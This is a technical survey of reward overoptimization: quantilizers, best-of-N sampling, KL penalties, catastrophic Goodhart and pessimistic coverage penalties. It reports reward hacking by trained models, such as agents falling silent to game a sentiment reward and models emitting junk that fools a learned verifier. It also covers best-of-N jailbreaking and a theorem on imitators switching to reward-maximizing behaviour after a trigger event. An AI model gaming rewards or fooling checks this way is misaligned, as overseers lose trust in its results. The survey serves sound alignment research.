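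Quantilizing loses its advantage if the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper limit. If no action can be more than 10 points worse than its proxy reward, taking the highest-scoring action guarantees 90. A 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 85, because every action it might choose could have the full hidden cost of 10. If the limit is 80 points instead, imitation is best, with a guarantee of 49.5. Carey's argument shows that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of imitation and taking the highest-scoring action.

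If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the demonstrators has any guarantee. An adversary can assign huge harms to the actions that another policy takes more often than the demonstrators did, and balance them with huge benefits from the actions it takes less often. Designers who rely on Taylor's bound therefore need reason to believe that the base policy's ordinary behaviour has no large benefits that the proxy misses.

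### Experiments with games and simulated robots

Carey tested quantilizers on three small control problems in 2019. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned to imitate the human runs with the highest proxy reward. Carey compared them with networks that imitated all the human runs and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxy.

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley must reach the top of a hill as quickly as possible, but the proxy reward was how far right the car was at each step. In Hopper, a one-legged robot must travel forward without falling, but the proxy was how far it leaned forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, an Atari game, the proxy was the game's score. The true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it scores points indefinitely.

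| Task | Human runs | Did Taylor's bound apply? | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | No | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | No | Much better at $q = 0.01$, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Yes | Somewhat worse |

The reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers and plain imitation both achieved more true reward than these agents in every task, so imitation was the stronger baseline.

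The results matched the theory poorly. Taylor's bound applied only to Video Pinball, where the implicit reward was never positive, yet quantilizing did not improve on imitation there and changing $q$ had no clear effect. Quantilizing clearly succeeded only in Hopper, where the bound did not apply. Forward lean was correlated with good performance in the human runs, so selecting runs by the proxy also selected better runs.

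This mismatch is consistent with the theorem, which limits the harm a quantilizer can do but does not imply that it will beat imitation. The networks were also only approximate quantilizers. They learned from a limited number of runs, and the top 1% of the Video Pinball data is only about four games. A network that imitates these games can also take actions that no human took, so its density ratio may exceed $1/q$. The evidence is also thin because Carey trained each quantilizer with only five random seeds, and the paper gives the smallest $q$ tested as 0.125 in one place and 0.01 in another.

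### Best-of-N as a close relative

Developers of language models often use a method that closely resembles quantilizing. Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It can return a particular response only if at least one of the $N$ draws produced it, and the probability of that is at most $N$ times the response's base probability. The density ratio is therefore at most $N$, which gives a bound of the same form as Taylor's:

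$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[c] \le N\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

In the example with 10,000 actions, the expected cost is about 1,000 for best-of-10 and about 9,950 for best-of-100, almost the same as for quantilizers with $q = 0.1$ and $q = 0.01$.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derived the exact probabilities. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than response $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-N returns $y$ with probability

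$$F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N = \pi_0(y)\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} F(y)^{N-1-i}\,F^-(y)^{i}.$$

The factored form on the right uses $F(y) - F^-(y) = \pi_0(y)$. Each of the $N$ terms is at most one, so the density ratio is again at most $N$. The terms are close to one only for responses near the top of the ranking. Under best-of-10, a rare response of median quality becomes about fifty times less likely than under the base policy.

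With the same limit on the density ratio, a quantilizer chooses higher-ranked responses on average than best-of-n sampling. Best-of-10 returns a response from outside the top tenth about 35% of the time, and its choice ranks on average at the 91st percentile of the base policy's responses, compared with the 95th for a 0.1-quantilizer. This follows from the optimality theorem, since the two have the same worst-case bound.

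Best-of-N stays closer to the base policy in KL divergence, however. Beirami and colleagues proved that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{best-of-}N \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

For $N = 10$ the limit is about 1.4, while a 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of $\log 10$, or about 2.3, if no single action straddles the cut-off. Researchers had commonly treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues refuted this with a model with only two equally likely responses. The KL divergence of best-of-$N$ from this model cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, but the formula gives 3.6 for $N = 100$ and grows without bound as $N$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so rare that the $N$ draws seldom contain duplicates.

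Real systems can satisfy the assumptions of the density-ratio bound for best-of-N, which is unusual among alignment guarantees. Developers only need to draw $N$ responses from the base policy and return one of them. The bound holds for any reward model, even one designed by an enemy. This comes close to a fourth-level contribution, a theorem that is true of a deployed system. But the bound is relative to the base policy's expected hidden cost, which may be unknown. It also doesn't extend to a model trained to imitate best-of-N outputs, as Meta did with Llama 2, because training can change the probabilities of other responses too.

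The bound can also help us understand attacks. Researchers have used best-of-N to jailbreak models, which means getting them to produce output their developers have tried to prevent. If a model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts on average, an attacker who draws 10,000 responses and picks the most harmful has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response.

Recent experiments on language models have mostly studied best-of-N and its variants rather than quantilizers under that name. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes overoptimization as a common result of increasing $N$. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were noise, about the level of disagreement among real annotators. In that experiment, best-of-N began to do worse once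 $N$ exceeded 16.

The density-ratio bound helps explain why a large $N$ is risky. Raising $N$ from 16 to 160 moves the average choice only from about the 94th to the 99th percentile on the proxy, but it raises the limit on hidden cost tenfold. The bound does not predict where performance will peak, because actual costs may be far below the limit. Bounds on regret need further assumptions about coverage.

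Several variants of best-of-N are designed to get more benefit with less risk. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft best-of-N, which gives developers finer control over how far to move from the base policy towards the highest-scoring response. Regularized best-of-N compares responses after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* instead uses a form of pessimism that lowers the reward estimates themselves.

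### Where a trusted base policy comes from

The guarantee depends on the base policy. Nobody knows how to write down a distribution of safe and useful actions for an open-ended task, so researchers usually propose learning one from human behaviour.

Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, examined this proposal for language models. Developers could train a model on human text, then prompt it to describe how a good person would carry out a task. But the prompt also fits people who wrongly believe they are good. If developers ask for an extremely capable person, the model may describe a biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier to create, or a deceptive AI system posing as a brilliant biologist.

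Jermyn concluded that quantilizing adds little to such a model, because whatever makes the quantilizer more powerful also makes it more dangerous. Probability theory supports part of this argument. If developers sample only from the fraction $p$ of a model's outputs that have some property, each of those outputs becomes exactly $1/p$ times as likely. Quantilizing is the special case in which the property is a high score. So if one output in a hundred reflects exceptional ability, selecting for ability carries the same worst-case risk as a 0.01-quantilizer. A prompt may not act as an exact filter, so even the $1/p$ bound may fail.

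A reader replied to Jermyn that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search freely for high-scoring actions, not to make generative models safer. The comparison assumes that the training distribution is safe and that the task does not require strict selection. This limits the claim to tasks that people already do fairly well. For example, a quantilizer based on human behaviour will rarely solve a quantum chemistry problem that almost no human could solve.

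The guarantee requires only that the base policy's average hidden cost be finite. Another commenter wrote that it requires a limit on the hidden cost of every action, but the costly action in the 10,000-action example could have any finite cost and the inequality would still hold. But the guarantee is useful only if the average is small, and very rare disasters make the average almost impossible to estimate from samples.

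A related objection applies to satisficing, the strategy of accepting any action that is good enough, because building a maximizer and letting it take over might be good enough. MIRI replies that a quantilizer can avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base policy. This works only if human engineers would almost never delegate in this way, because a 0.001-quantilizer might do so a thousand times as often as they would.

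### Repeated decisions

According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This happens because density ratios multiply across rounds. Suppose a human trader sells a large block of shares on one day in ten, independently of the other days, and the market crashes only if the trader sells on ten days in a row. Over ten days, the human causes a crash with probability $10^{-10}$. If selling has the highest proxy reward, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses separately each day sells every day and certainly causes a crash. Its density ratio is 10 for each day but $10^{10}$ for the ten-day sequence.

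The problem does not arise if each day's hidden cost depends only on that day's action and the decisions don't affect one another, because the total expected cost is then at most ten times the human's total. But real harms often depend on combinations of actions.

A quantilizer can restore the original bound by choosing a plan for all ten days at once. Its chance of causing a crash is then at most $10^{-9}$. But it earns much less proxy reward, because the best tenth of the human's ten-day plans involve selling on fewer than three days on average.

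An intermediate solution exists for a known, finite Markov decision process in which the hidden penalties attach to individual states and add up over time. Designers can penalize a policy according to how much more often it visits any state than the base policy does, and linear programming finds the best policy under this penalty in polynomial time. The designers must know how the world responds to each action, and must describe the states in enough detail to distinguish a trader who has already sold nine times from one who has not sold.

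The same choice between quantilizing single steps and whole sequences arises with language models. A system that quantilized each token with $q = 0.9$ could make a 100-token response about 38,000 times more likely than under the trusted distribution. Best-of-N avoids this by comparing whole responses, treating each as a single action. The problem returns when the model works as an agent and makes many such choices in a row.

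### Limited output and limited optimization

A 2021 post listed on the *Quantilization* page of the online forum LessWrong argues that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer with a bounded amount of output. If so, quantilizers are no safer than a powerful optimizer that can send only short messages, and such an optimizer might still do great harm.

One half of the argument starts with a long list of strategies drawn at random from the base policy. About one in every $1/q$ of them belongs to the top fraction $q$, so an optimizer that can refer to this list needs only about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits to name a strategy as good as a quantilizer's, or about ten bits when $q = 0.001$. In the other half, an optimizer has found the best possible $n$-bit message. If the base policy sends that message with probability about $2^{-n}$, a quantilizer with $q$ slightly below $2^{-n}$ does equally well.

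The equivalence concerns how well the two systems achieve the proxy goal, not how much hidden harm they may do. An optimizer that picks from a random list of strategies is performing best-of-N, so the bound on hidden harm still applies, but there is no such bound for an optimizer that may send any ten-bit message. The second half of the argument also requires a base policy that sends every short message with reasonable probability. Taylor's proposal needs a base policy that almost never sends dangerous messages, so the equivalence fails for the kind of base policy that makes quantilizers attractive.

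The argument does highlight how little selection a quantilizer performs. Jermyn makes the same point in terms of compute, since a gain of $\log_2(1/q)$ bits requires about $1/q$ samples. A thousand samples give about ten bits, and a million give about twenty. A developer might do better to use the same compute on a larger model. Taylor suggested that a "targeted" quantilizer could gain more by having a low impact only in some restricted domain, but Jermyn could not see where the improvement would come from, since the algorithm appeared to be the same.

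### Building one

One of the people who wrote a proposal for risk-averse AI told readers of the research organization Forethought's newsletter that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. *Quantilization* likewise describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

This seems too pessimistic for a single response from a language model. Developers can draw a large sample from the base policy, use a reward model to find the score that marks the top 1%, and then keep drawing until a response exceeds it. The last step takes about a hundred draws on average, and the result is a 0.01-quantilizer, apart from the error in estimating the cut-off. Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at a form of quantilization in 2017 for planning with a learned world model, using the performance the model predicted as their proxy.

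Training is harder because it changes the policy itself. One of Jermyn's readers suggested training a second model on the selected outputs to save the compute used by repeated sampling. But a low training loss doesn't limit the density ratio on rare responses, where the hidden harm may lie. The difficulty grows if developers repeat the process, using each new model as the next base policy. Even if every round worked perfectly and kept the better half of the outputs, the density ratio relative to the original model could reach about a million after twenty rounds.

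## What a KL penalty guarantees when the reward is wrong

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any single response can become, while the KL penalty in most RLHF systems limits an average over responses. Developers hope the penalty will keep the model close enough to its base policy for the proxy reward to stay roughly accurate. Theorists have found conditions under which this works, and others under which the proxy reward can have an enormous error even when the KL divergence is tiny. Many developers of reasoning models have stopped using the penalty.

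### The overoptimization curve

The standard measurements of overoptimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Three OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The gain in gold reward closely followed

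$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so the decline began later.

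The researchers chose the best-of-N formula by fitting curves to data up to $N = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, rather than deriving it from a theorem. It then correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model.

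KL divergence gave smooth curves for each method separately, but it was a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the base policy than best-of-N did for a similar amount of optimization. At any given distance from the base policy, models trained with a KL penalty had about the same gold reward as models trained without one, so the penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early. The researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

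Later theory explains the rising part of the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy learns about these rewards only from $M$ comparisons and has a KL divergence of at most $K$, its gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

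where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The term in $K$ gives the square-root rise. The term in $M$ gives a ceiling that more optimization cannot lift, and that more data lifts only slowly. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats of divergence.

In experiments with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. The fit was close, but for the smallest proxy model $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The theorem also does not predict the decline after the peak, because it bounds what the best possible use of the data could achieve.

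### Rare actions

The curves describe average reward, and a policy with a good average can still take a terrible action too often, even when the KL divergence is small. For example, suppose training raises an action's probability from one in a million to 1% and leaves the relative odds of all other actions unchanged. The density ratio for that action is then 10,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats.

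A KL limit does provide some protection. If the base policy takes an action with probability $p$, a policy within $K$ nats can take it with probability $a$ only if

$$a\log\frac{a}{p} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-p} \le K.$$

If the base policy takes an action with probability one in a million, a KL limit of 1 nat allows the trained policy to take it about 10% of the time, and a limit of 10 nats allows about 76%. Best-of-60,000 sampling also has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the base policy, but it can multiply an action's probability by at most 60,000, so it can take this action at most 6% of the time. Two policies with the same KL divergence from the base can therefore have very different worst cases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that small, well-targeted changes could alter a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

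### Heavy-tailed errors

Whether a reward-maximizing policy would exploit this loophole depends on how large the errors in the reward can be. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error, and ask how often $X$ takes extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Financial returns are an example.

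Their main theorem concerns a base policy whose proxy reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean. For any target average proxy reward and any positive limit on the KL divergence, however small, some policy meets both.

The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a high threshold $t$ and scale up the probability of all responses with proxy reward above $t$, until together they have probability $c/t$. These responses are each worth more than $t$, so they add at least about $c$ to the average. If the base policy exceeds the threshold with probability $\bar F(t)$, the KL divergence is at most roughly

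$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed distribution, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence approaches zero as the threshold rises, while the gain in proxy reward stays at $c$ or more. The table gives the KL divergence from raising the average proxy reward by at least 10, for a heavy tail with $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$ and a light one with $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$.

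| Threshold $t$ | New probability above $t$ | KL with heavy tail | KL with light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Repeating the construction with a larger $c$ raises the proxy reward without limit. But if the true utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base has almost the same average utility as the base, so the policy's huge proxy reward is almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

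They also show that a language model could carry out such a policy. The model only appends tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so any reweighting of finished texts corresponds to some rule for choosing the next token. Strengthening the penalty does not help. In the closed-form solution for KL-penalized training, the normalizing sum $Z$ is infinite for every penalty strength, so no optimal policy exists.

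The theorem does not show that training will find these policies. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that many other kinds of policy also have high proxy reward, and training might instead find policies that have a large KL divergence and are real improvements. A model with a limit on response length has only finitely many possible responses, so its reward has a maximum. The theorem then applies only approximately, when the most extreme rewards are large enough.

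Developers can rule out the problem by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce its own error. If designers capped a trading system's reward for profits and losses, the system would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Light-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty.

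For a penalty of strength $\beta$, the closed-form solution multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$. Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the factor $e^{X/\beta}$ does not change the distribution of $V$, while $e^{V/\beta}$ makes high-utility responses more common. True utility therefore never declines as the penalty weakens, so overoptimization does not occur. If $V$ and $X$ are normal with variances of 1 and 4, true utility accounts for only a fifth of the gain in proxy reward, but it keeps rising as the penalty weakens.

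The argument depends heavily on the reward model's errors being independent of utility. Suppose utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. For responses within one standard deviation of the average, the reward model makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and it scores all other responses without error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to ordinary responses with large positive errors, because outstanding responses are much rarer. Kwa and colleagues say that selecting for ever higher scores brings average utility back to zero. Direct calculation gives a limit of one standard deviation above the average, but in either case utility eventually stops improving.

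To find out which theorem applies to real reward models, "Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open ones, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that the results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous.

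Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the paper also reports an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence but raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Selecting among ordinary responses raises the reward far more for the same KL divergence.

These tests are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in two models, but they measured the reward and not its error, which nobody can observe directly. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

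If reward errors are light-tailed, the overoptimization seen in practice needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think it probably occurs because error and utility are dependent. The features that earn undeserved reward, such as excessive length, may also make a response worse. They also suggest that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones do not. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. The penalty fails when errors are heavy-tailed, and when they are light-tailed it guarantees success only if error and utility are independent, which is probably false. The penalty may still help in practice, but part of RLHF's success must come from the reward models, the training process or the limited ability of current models to find errors.

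### An imitator is not the person it imitates

A policy that stays very close to its base policy is still only as safe as that base. In RLHF, the base policy is a model trained to imitate people. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether a policy that stays close to this model also stays close to how those people would behave.

A policy with a small KL divergence to a model that imitates a person need not have a small divergence to the person, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. Suppose a human operator never disables an alarm, while a model that imitates the operator disables it 1% of the time. The KL divergence from the operator to the imitator is only about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence to the imitator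 but infinite divergence to the operator, because it sometimes does what the operator never does. Imitation training makes the divergence from person to model small, but this does little to limit the divergence from model to person.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows how a clever optimizer could use this gap. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian that assigns initial weight to every computer program that might describe the human's behaviour, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. The theorem requires an event that has never happened before and takes few bits to describe, such as the calendar reaching the year 2040.

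1. Take any program that predicts the human well. Write a second program that behaves identically until 2040 and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, $\Delta$. It needs a description of the event, the reward function, a number that specifies the target reward, and a short search procedure.
3. All data from before 2040 fit both programs equally well, so the second still has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first.
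4. When 2040 arrives, the imitator therefore gives the reward-maximizing policy a share of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of its predictions. Switching to that policy costs at most about $\Delta$ bits of KL divergence, or $0.69\Delta$ nats, over the agent's entire remaining life.

The imitator is behaving rationally. It has never seen the human in 2040, so it cannot exclude a change in behaviour, and it gives more weight to simple possibilities. More data from before 2040 would not help, because both programs fit those data too. As data accumulate and simple events occur, the simplest event that has not yet occurred can take longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

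This is a problem only if near-maximal reward requires unsafe behaviour and the agent can find that behaviour. The ideal imitator is also uncomputable, and no trained network reasons exactly as it does. The theorem is best read as a warning that better imitation, in the Bayesian sense, does not necessarily make a KL limit safer. Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base policy to a pessimistic imitator that asks for help, rather than giving up KL divergence for a simpler measure of distance. They prove that a limit on total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event, would perform even worse.

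### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in a real language model, the open Mixtral 8x7B. The model played a teacher in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. The conversation ended after 256 tokens.

Ordinary KL penalties were hard to tune in this setting because they were either too weak to matter once the agent found a good strategy or too strong for it to learn anything. So the researchers built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

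The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student was too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. These agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. They used much of their budget near the start, because once the transcript contained a few empty turns, the base model assigned a higher probability to further empty turns. The agents with 10 nats had too small a budget to change the spacing, and they fell silent less consistently.

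GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and judged the original model better than the 20-nat agents 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agents 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agents were silent in a larger share of their turns, even though their budget per token was smaller, because they had already used the KL divergence needed to change the pattern. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total KL divergence rather than the average per token.

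The paper also estimates that the agents had probably moved further from human behaviour than from the base model's. A budget of 10 nats corresponds roughly to behaviour that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations, and real teachers surely respond with repeated silence less often than that.

The experiment supports the idea that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple pattern while keeping the KL divergence low. It does not test the whole theorem, because Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator and the experiment did not include an unprecedented event that triggered a switch. It also does not confirm that reward-maximizing policies tend to be simple, since silence is simple whether or not it earns reward. The experiment used a crude reward and a handful of training runs, and the failure it produced, a rude teacher, was not catastrophic. It does not estimate how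 often commercial RLHF has similar problems.

### Current practice on checkable tasks

These theorems matter most to developers who rely on a KL penalty, and many no longer use one for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest reason. A learned reward model is accurate only near its training data, so it makes sense to keep the policy close to that data, but a rule that compares an answer with the known solution stays equally accurate however far the policy moves. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the base model during training.

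Other developers give different reasons for removing the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe, removes it because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, calls removal common practice and finds that it caused neither overoptimization nor unstable training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the penalty because two copies of the model did not fit in the memory of two GPUs. By 2026, a paper on training methods such as *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) could set the penalty to zero with little justification beyond a reference to recent work.

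The final reinforcement learning stage in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) mixed reasoning and agent tasks with general requests, which a reward model scored against written criteria. DeepSeek kept the KL term but varied its strength by subject, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. *GUI-Libra* (2026) argues for a small penalty when training agents that operate graphical interfaces, whose steps automatic checks can only partly verify. Without the penalty, the agents' behaviour lost its variety early in training, and their scores on recorded tasks became less predictive of success on live ones.

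Developers who trust their checks tend to drop the penalty, and some with less reliable rewards keep it. This pattern comes from published recipes, mostly for open models, and does not show what the leading closed laboratories do.

The KL term in a training recipe also doesn't always match the one in the theorems. Developers estimate the divergence from samples, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that one common way of adding this estimate to the loss biases training and worsens results. DeepSeek corrected a related error in its recipe.

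Sometimes the divergence is from a different policy altogether:

- In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a baseline method collapsed without a KL penalty, but this penalty kept the model close to its own recent version. Such a penalty limits the size of each step and not the total distance travelled.
- *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results in RLHF from periodically replacing the base policy with the current one, which moves the anchor that the theorems treat as fixed.
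- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses KL divergence to make one model imitate several specialist models. If reinforcement learning has taught a specialist to exploit its reward, staying close to that specialist offers no protection.

### Rewards of zero and one

The theorem on heavy-tailed errors does not apply to an automatic check that returns 1 or 0, because the error can never exceed 1. This partly supports the decision to drop the KL penalty, but checks can still accept wrong answers, and the policy can learn to produce them. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a model trained against a learned verifier of mathematical answers began to output single opening braces and long runs of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted as correct. Accuracy fell and the training run collapsed. Liu, Chen and colleagues' argument about fixed rules does not cover this kind of verifier, which is a neural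 network. Fixed rules can also fail, for instance when a program passes the available tests but fails on other inputs.

Without a KL penalty, the training objective rewards fooling the check as much as solving the task, so a policy that always fools the check earns the maximum reward of 1, just as a policy that is always correct does. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the underlying point that an objective with no KL term does not refer to the base model.

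A KL penalty would break this tie. Suppose 10% of the base policy's answers are correct, 1% are wrong but accepted by the check, and 89% are rejected. The closed-form solution multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so correct answers remain ten times as common as accepted errors. Accepted errors therefore make up at most about 9% of the optimal policy's answers, however weak the penalty. As the penalty approaches zero, this policy approaches the base policy restricted to accepted answers, which is a quantilizer with $q = 0.11$. No answer becomes more than about nine times as likely, so Taylor's bound on hidden cost holds.

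This guarantee applies only to the exact optimum, and training may not reach it or may do harm on the way. A network cannot adjust each answer separately, so an update that makes correct answers more likely can also make similar-looking errors more likely. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) model this process without a KL penalty and derive the exact condition under which reward rises while correctness falls. The risk grows when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones even more strongly favour errors that the verifier accepts. Moya and colleagues then produced this pattern in a language model.

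Adding a KL penalty to such training can limit the size of the change but cannot reliably control its direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a bandit model of noisy checks in which one form of the penalty pulls the total share of bad answers back towards its level in the base policy, which helps if that level is low. Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit. If some accepted answers are correct and others are errors, swapping which ones are correct would not change any reward, sampled answer or KL divergence. Therefore, no method that uses only this information can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer correct answers.

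Overcoming this limit requires new information about which answers are correct. Moya and colleagues audited some of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the direction of training. In their language model, this reduced accepted errors and increased the number of correct answers.

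## Coverage and pessimism against reward overoptimization

Developers who must rely on a learned reward model need a penalty that reacts to rare responses the model scores inaccurately, which a KL penalty can miss. Theorists derived a stricter penalty from the study of offline bandits, where a learner has a fixed batch of past data and cannot try anything new. They proved guarantees for it and tested it on language models.

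### Where a reward estimate is reliable

Suppose a hospital gave one treatment to 10,000 patients, of whom 60% recovered, and another to two patients, who both recovered. An analyst who picks the treatment with the higher recovery rate would pick the second on almost no evidence. If the hospital had thousands of rarely tried treatments, some would have perfect records by luck, and the analyst would almost always pick one of those.

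A reward model has the same weakness. It learns mostly from responses that the base policy $\pi_0$ gives often, so its scores for unusual responses are partly guesses. Coverage measures how well the base policy's responses represent those of another policy $\pi$:

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

This is the average density ratio over $\pi$'s own responses, so a low number means good coverage. The base policy has $C = 1$. The policy in the earlier example, which raised one action's probability from one in a million to 1%, had a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, but its $C$ is about 101.

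Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits its average error on $\pi$'s responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\hat r - r| = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\,|\hat r - r|\right] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}.$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02, the average error is at most 0.04 for a policy with $C = 4$, but it could reach 0.2 for one with $C = 100$. The quantity $C(\pi) - 1$ is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the two policies, apart from a factor of one half in some papers. A χ² penalty therefore lowers a policy's score according to how much reward error the policy might be exploiting, whereas KL divergence gives no such bound on that error.

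### The principle of pessimism

A pessimistic learner scores each option by a low estimate that is still consistent with the data, then picks the option with the highest score. In the hospital example, the standard 95% lower confidence bound on the recovery rate is 58.8% for the first treatment and 13.5% for the second, so the learner picks the first.

The general argument takes two steps. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true average reward and $\underline{J}(\pi)$ a lower estimate that never exceeds it. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest lower estimate, then for any comparator $\pi^*$

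$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - \underline{J}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; J(\pi^*) - \underline{J}(\pi^*).$$

The right-hand side depends only on how uncertain the learner is about $\pi^*$, so the data need to cover only one good policy. A learner that maximizes an ordinary estimate needs data that cover every policy it might choose, because it may otherwise choose one whose value it badly overestimates.

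Pessimism can also leave a learner with no basis for choosing. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case in which several reward functions fit the data and neither of two candidate responses is good under all of them. Scoring each response by its lowest reward under these functions gives both zero, even though one of them is good.

### A small change to DPO

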